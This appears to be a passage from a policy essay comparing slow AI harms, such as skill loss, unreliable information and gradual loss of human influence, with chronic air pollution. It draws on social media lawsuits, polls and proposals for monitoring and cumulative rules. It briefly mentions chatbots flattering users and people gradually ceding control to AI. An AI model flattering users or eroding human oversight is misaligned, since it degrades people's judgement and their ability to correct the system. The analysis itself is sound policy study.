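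The courts dealt with specific causation. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). A New Mexico jury had found against Meta the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). In June the judge in Los Angeles refused to overturn the verdict there (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta has since appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

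Under California law, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, so the woman did not have to show that social media had doubled her risk. Jurors could consider her own history as well as the statistics. Their verdict suggests that a victim of a slow harm can win while scientists still disagree, though it does not settle whether social media harms young people in general.

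States avoided much of this difficulty by suing over deceptive or unfair practices, which did not require them to link each child's illness to a particular feature. A state can also sue on behalf of families whose individual losses would not justify hiring a lawyer. On 26 August, a week into a federal trial, Meta settled with 48 states. The company will pay up to $18 billion over ten years and disable features such as like counts (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES*). Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day (ABC News, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). The agreement needed a court's approval. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

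Meta will pay the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims*. A company that limits teenagers' use on its own may lose them to a rival, and this condition gives the states a reason to seek the same limits from Meta's competitors. The money matters less to Meta, since even the maximum comes to $1.8 billion a year, under 1% of its 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion.

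Jury selection in another trial, of claims against Meta and Snap, began in October (CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*). On 30 October, Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported that Meta had settled with a teenage plaintiff partway through a trial. Such settlements leave disputes about causation undecided.

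This history is strong evidence against the claim that only a disaster can bring a chronic harm under control, but it gives less reason to expect timely correction. Children who joined Facebook in 2006 were in their thirties when Meta settled. Campaigners also had advantages that they would lack against gradual disempowerment. Parents could watch their children using the platforms, a few companies owned most of the platforms, and leaked documents revealed what one of those companies knew. The families of children who had died could speak to journalists and legislators.

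The lawsuits over chatbots suggest that governments can apply what they learn from one slow harm to the next. About 17 years passed between Facebook opening to teenagers and the main state lawsuits against Meta. Florida sued OpenAI less than four years after ChatGPT's release, using much the same kind of law. Fewer states have sued so far, with eight doing so in October compared with the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023.

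### What people tell pollsters

Polls can help show whether the public has failed to notice a harm or has noticed it but received no response. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. In June 2025, 50% of about 5,000 adults were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Most of the increase came by 2023, and the figure then stayed almost level.

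In the same survey, 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and 16% expected it to make them better. Half thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and only 5% thought it would make them better. Many people worried about these slow, diffuse harms without a disaster to prompt them.

Opinion seems to have become more negative since then. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of about 1,400 American adults, 70% thought advances in AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. About three-quarters said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

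In the terms of Wlezien's thermostat model, the public already wants more policy than it has. On employment in particular, the polls are more consistent with a failure to respond than a failure to notice. But most of the poll questions ask what people expect, and people can expect a harm they have read about without noticing any change themselves. In the experiments on learning and flattery, participants often failed to recognise effects on their own skill or judgement. Someone could therefore tell a pollster that AI weakens people's thinking without realising that it has weakened their own.

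The polls also mention AI in the question, so they don't measure how much voters care about it unprompted. As with pollution in the 1960s, people may call a problem serious for years before they rank it among the most urgent. Majority support for "more regulation" also doesn't mean that a majority supports any particular rule. Campaigners against social media could ask for a minimum age, which voters easily understood, but people who worry about missing jobs or unreliable information have not yet agreed on an equally simple demand.

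## Which AI harms resemble chronic pollution

People worried about missing jobs or unreliable information could call for a remedy used against air pollution, such as a legal limit on the total. Whether that would make sense depends on how closely these harms resemble air pollution, because a harm can be just as slow and widespread but persist for different reasons and not respond to the same remedies.

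### When an analogy counts as evidence

In an argument from analogy, we infer that two things alike in some known ways also share a further feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who suggested in 1785 that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. Counting similarities, as Reid did, is a poor method because many similarities have no bearing on the conclusion.

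The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The known similarities must be causally related to the feature one wants to infer, and the second case must not lack any essential property or cause of the first. Critics find the causal condition too strict. Benjamin Franklin, for example, predicted that metal points would attract lightning from a list of properties lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. But Franklin could test his prediction with an experiment. Nobody can run an experiment on whether societies will correct gradual disempowerment in time, so asking for shared causes is reasonable here.

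Smoke pollution persisted because polluters did not pay for the damage, smoke from many small sources mixed in the same air, and the illnesses it caused looked like other illnesses. Societies corrected it because people could measure it, campaign and vote against it, and switch to cleaner fuels. An AI harm that persists for the same reasons will probably last as smoke did, and there is reason to expect a similar correction only if people can also measure the harm, oppose it politically, and switch to less harmful alternatives.

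Air pollution is also a fairly encouraging comparison. Two other comparisons, with PFAS and plastics, give less reason to expect societal correction. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with PFAS, a group of synthetic chemicals. Toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont found signs of liver damage in rats around 1961, but the company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. Just Security compares AI with plastics, for which the United States published a non-binding national strategy in 2024.

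### Earlier comparisons with pollution

Thomas and Bartolo argue that algorithms, like pollution, can harm a whole community. They give the example of American unemployment offices that began using ID.me, a service that checks identity by facial recognition. It failed to recognise Bill Baine, who went without benefits for months. The number of people receiving benefits fell by 40% in three weeks. Some of those who stopped receiving them were presumably fraudsters, but nobody knows how many were people like Baine.

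Smuha had already used environmental law as a model for governing AI. This use of the analogy is more cautious because it borrows legal tools without predicting that AI harms will develop as pollution did. In 2023, Jun-E Tan objected that Smuha had not clearly separated harm to society from the sum of harms to individuals. Tan suggests that societal harm consists of damaged relationships, as when recommendation systems show younger and older people such different material that they stop trusting each other. If so, no measurement of individuals would capture all of the harm.

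*The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) makes the most literal version of the comparison, treating supposedly low-risk AI systems as contaminants of the mental environment. It describes exposure by frequency, duration, intensity, the number of different systems and the user's stage of life. It also distinguishes three ways in which effects might build up: they might add together, amplify one another, or stay negligible until exposure passes a threshold.

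How harms combine affects what regulators can detect. Suppose a person uses ten systems. If each lowers a test score for attention by half a point and the effects add up, the person loses five points, but a regulator who tests one system finds a loss of only half a point. If the harm begins only at the eighth system, the regulator finds none. Šucha concedes that much of the evidence is correlational and many of the effects are small. The best-supported example is that people who rely on satellite navigation tend to have poorer spatial memory.

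*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction between personal exposure, from choosing to use AI, and ambient exposure, from living among people and institutions that use it. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still have an insurance claim decided by AI. The paper also warns against treating AI as a poison, since moderate use might help people and heavy use harm them.

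### Sorting the harms

The table sorts eight AI harms by the three properties that make a harm likely to escape correction.

| Harm | Cumulative? | Hard to attribute? | No focusing event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by AI agents | No | Usually not | No |
| Fraud using AI | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Biased decisions | Yes | Yes for one person, less so for a population | Partly |
| Dependence on chatbots | Yes | Yes | Partly |
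| Weaker entry-level hiring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of skill | Yes | Yes, unless somebody tests for it | Yes |
| Uniform or unreliable information | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Loss of political influence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Several of these placements are debatable. Cyberattacks are sudden, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that some could go unreported, and cites a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems as well as the Australian breach. Fraud losses are large in total, but each victim knows that money is gone and can complain without knowing whether AI was involved. Insurers can also price these losses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) notes that insurance works best when victims and losses are easy to identify, and worst for complex harms that spread slowly.

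Biased decisions are hard for a rejected applicant to detect, but anyone with the full records can compare rejection rates between groups, much as epidemiologists compare death rates between cities. This comparison doesn't show which differences are unfair. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, thought that discrimination and pollution of the information ecosystem were both hard to tackle, partly because people disagree about the right answer. Dependence on chatbots has had some focusing events, such as the deaths of users and lawsuits by their families.

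Weaker hiring has all three properties, but it differs from pollution because a society may be glad to lose some kinds of job if better ones replace them, while nobody wants soot for its own sake. A legal limit on the total number of missing jobs would therefore make little sense. Weaker hiring does resemble pollution in its effect on training. A firm that stops taking beginners can still hire experienced workers whom other firms trained, so it uses up a shared supply of trained workers without paying for their training.

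Loss of skill is closer to smoking than to smog, because most of the harm falls on the person who chose the exposure. But it also harms people who depend on that person's skill, such as a doctor's patients.

Unreliable information is the AI harm that most resembles chronic pollution. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models a platform where everyone who adds AI material makes it slightly harder for everyone else to find what they want, and pays nothing for it. The problem would remain even if every copyright dispute were resolved. Competition between AI companies would not solve it either, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because nearly all generative systems risk spreading false content.

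Loss of political influence also has many small contributors who do not bear the total harm. But it fails Hesse's second condition if people lose enough influence, because they used that same influence to correct air pollution.

### Which drivers of cleaner air exist for AI

**A visible episode** is easier to imagine for damage to shared knowledge than for disempowerment. A forged recording might decide an election, although the public would probably demand action against forgeries and not against the slow decline of reliable sources. On disempowerment, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect small losses of control until they have already ceded authority. A long outage at a major AI provider might make disempowerment visible. If it left a government unable to pay pensions for a week, people would learn how much the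 government had delegated to AI.

There are several candidates for **a measurable quantity**. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) proposes an Information Pollution Index. Sharma and colleagues tracked signs that users were vulnerable and found them at a moderate level in about 4% of rated conversations by November 2025. For political influence, Smuha points to existing indices that divide the rule of law into parts. But an index score, unlike a microgram of soot, depends on how the index's designers weight its parts, so a government that disliked its score could dispute the weights.

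Comparison groups are scarce, and the people who still avoid AI are unrepresentative. In a 2025 survey that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 73% of American adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree. But researchers don't need a group with no exposure. Nobody in the Six Cities study breathed perfectly clean air, so the researchers compared places with more and less pollution. Differences between national AI laws could provide similar variation, as could a platform that changes its safety filters in one country first. Such comparisons would work better for studying declines in epistemic quality than for studying disempowerment, which might take decades and spread across borders.

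**Organised campaigners** exist, but few address slow harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. Reading about human extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. PauseAI, which campaigns about that risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest. Gradual disempowerment may be even harder to explain, though campaigners could present it through jobs or public services.

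Jedlička argues that this wave of automation threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were. The public may also blame AI for layoffs whether or not it caused them, so people could mobilise before there is good evidence. But people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies could form a bloc that defends the industry, as mining towns defended coal. Journalists, teachers and the editors of reference works are the natural campaigners for shared knowledge. They are few enough to organise and would each lose a lot, and Olson expected groups to act under those conditions.

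**An affordable substitute** did much to clear Britain's smoke, as gas became a cheaper alternative to coal over time. The two harms differ most in their substitutes. AI products that harm epistemic quality have substitutes at a similar price, such as a tutor that gives hints or a chatbot that does not flatter, although users may like them less. The substitute for an AI decision-maker is a person, who may become relatively more expensive as AI gets cheaper. If a human decision costs $20 and an AI decision costs $10, keeping the human doubles the cost, but if the price of the AI decision falls to $1, the human costs 20 times as much.

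**Firms that gain from uniform rules** have been important supporters of environmental law. Smuha notes that the European Community's first environmental measures were mainly meant to stop different national standards from obstructing trade. AI companies that face conflicting laws on chatbots or labelling may likewise prefer a single standard, though perhaps a weak one. Otherwise, they have little reason to ask for rules on diffuse harms, because the harms fall on others (Kolt, 2024). An employer that wanted to keep its staff could benefit from a rule that stopped rivals from automating, but the rule would have to cover foreign rivals too, and AI companies would lose sales.

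### How AI differs from air

The most serious difference making AI harms harder to correct than smoke is that AI may damage the means of correction themselves, as in the simple model of pressure. That damage could extend to the tools society uses to measure harm. Londoners learned how deadly the Great Smog was because officials counted deaths. Parikh and colleagues report that algorithms already estimate the causes of death in places where many people die outside the health system. Those estimates may well be better than none, but a society that relies on AI to measure AI's effects needs some independent way to check the results.

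AI also changes while researchers are studying it. The Six Cities researchers followed people for 14 to 16 years, and ChatGPT is four years old. By the time a similar study of chatbots ended, its participants would have used many different systems, and the results might not apply to the systems in use by then. Šucha suggests simulating populations of artificial people instead of waiting. Simulations can show what follows from a theory of how AI affects people, but confirming the theory would still require evidence from real people, which the cohort studies provided for fine particles.

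There is no agreed unit for measuring exposure to AI. An hour with a chatbot might teach a student algebra or confirm someone's delusion, so total hours would count benefits and harms together. Limits on speech also raise objections that don't apply to limits on soot.

AI harms could be easier to attribute than air pollution ever was, which would favour correction, because smoke disperses while digital use leaves records that can show who used which system and when. At present, though, companies hold most of these records, which omit people who do not use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on such records to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

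AI can also read those records. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 1.5 million conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed would need more than 60 years of full-time work. AI made it possible to look for a harm that appears in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The classifier may have the same blind spots as the chatbot it checks, so people still need to test it on a sample.

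Finally, a remedy for an AI harm can spread quickly. A company can change a chatbot for all of its users in a day, whereas Greater Manchester had to convert its fireplaces one home at a time and needed until 1990 to finish. Such a change helps with flattery or false information, but much less with lost skills or a government department that has dismissed the people who knew how to run it.

### Substitutes for a disaster

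**Standing public measurement** would repair the first link, which is noticing the harm. Smuha proposes an agency to monitor AI's effects on society, modelled on the European Environment Agency. Šucha would add tests of attention and independent decision-making to existing programmes such as the PISA school assessments and the European Social Survey. Current measurement has gaps. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that linked AI use to health, and according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), evaluators test models while data on their real-world impact "does not even exist".

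Delhi shows that readings alone may achieve little, and measurement can also delay action. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, quoted in the essay on forever chemicals, called formal risk assessment a "massive overcomplication" that could become a permanent reason to wait. Whoever chooses the method of assessment can also influence the result. In May 2025, President Trump, without citing new evidence, ordered American nuclear regulators to reconsider their assumption that even small doses of radiation carry some risk. In 1983, the US National Academy of Sciences recommended keeping risk assessment separate from the decision about what to do. That separation would also help an AI monitoring agency, but it works only while governments respect it.

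**Cumulative impact assessment** would make harms easier to attribute by examining systems together. Smuha criticised the first draft of the EU AI Act for judging each high-risk system in isolation. She would require public assessments that anyone could comment on, as European law does for large building projects. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) calls for audits to follow effects along the whole chain of companies that build on a model. Šucha wants developers to consider what other AI their users already encounter.

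A developer seldom knows how its system interacts with other systems. Twenty systems can form 190 pairs, and nobody has measured how the systems in most of those pairs interact. Companies might fill long documents with guesses, which would make their products look safer than anyone could know them to be. A public agency with access to several companies' records could assess these interactions better than any single developer.

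Agreeing on limits in advance would repair rule-making, because people would argue about whether to act before anyone had a product or a reputation to defend. Gomez and colleagues point to the Bank of England, which makes financial firms define the point at which disruption becomes intolerable. They also found that AI companies' figures are not yet comparable, because OpenAI counts distressed users while Anthropic rates conversations. Banks had to agree on common categories before they could monitor their losses against a tolerance.

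An alarm that responds to abnormal change would miss a harm that grows steadily. If the alarm tolerates a 10% rise each year, a harm that grows by 9% a year never triggers it, yet more than doubles in ten years. Measuring the total change from a fixed date would solve this. Setting the limit is harder, because nobody knows at what level a loss of human influence becomes irreversible, and a limit set too high could give false comfort. It would be safer to choose a level at which people could still easily reverse the change, perhaps by testing whether a tax office can work without AI.

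**Rules on total effects** would fix both rule-making and enforcement, since nobody would have to prove which system harmed which person. Ambient air standards work this way. For AI, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* treats pollution of the information environment as a harm that companies impose on others, and Tech Policy Press' *Building an AI Superfund* identifies the most widely used models as likely contributors to any harm from overreliance on AI.

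The model in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* gives a reason to apply such rules early. It assumes that the cost to everyone else is:

Cost = β ln(1 + ηD)

Here D is the amount of AI activity on a platform, and β and η set the scale. With β at 10 and η at 1, the harm is about 24 when D is 10. Halving D to 5 reduces the harm by only a quarter, to about 18, because the first additions do the most damage. The formula is an assumption, but if it is roughly right, a rule introduced late would have to remove most of the AI activity to make much difference.

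A rule on total information quality is dangerous mainly because somebody has to decide what counts as pollution. Thomas and Bartolo warn that governments could use laws against disinformation to silence their opponents, which would damage the shared knowledge the rule was meant to protect. Limits on volume don't require anyone to judge content, but they restrict good work along with bad, as arXiv's cap on submissions does. A limit on total political influence raises a different problem, because no one has worked out how to divide the permitted total among thousands of employers and government offices.

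None of these four measures would mobilise anybody, and a government that lost interest could let them all lapse. Smuha's answer is to let anyone challenge public decisions about AI in court, as they can under European environmental law. But such challenges need a legal duty to enforce, like the EPA's duty to review its air standards.
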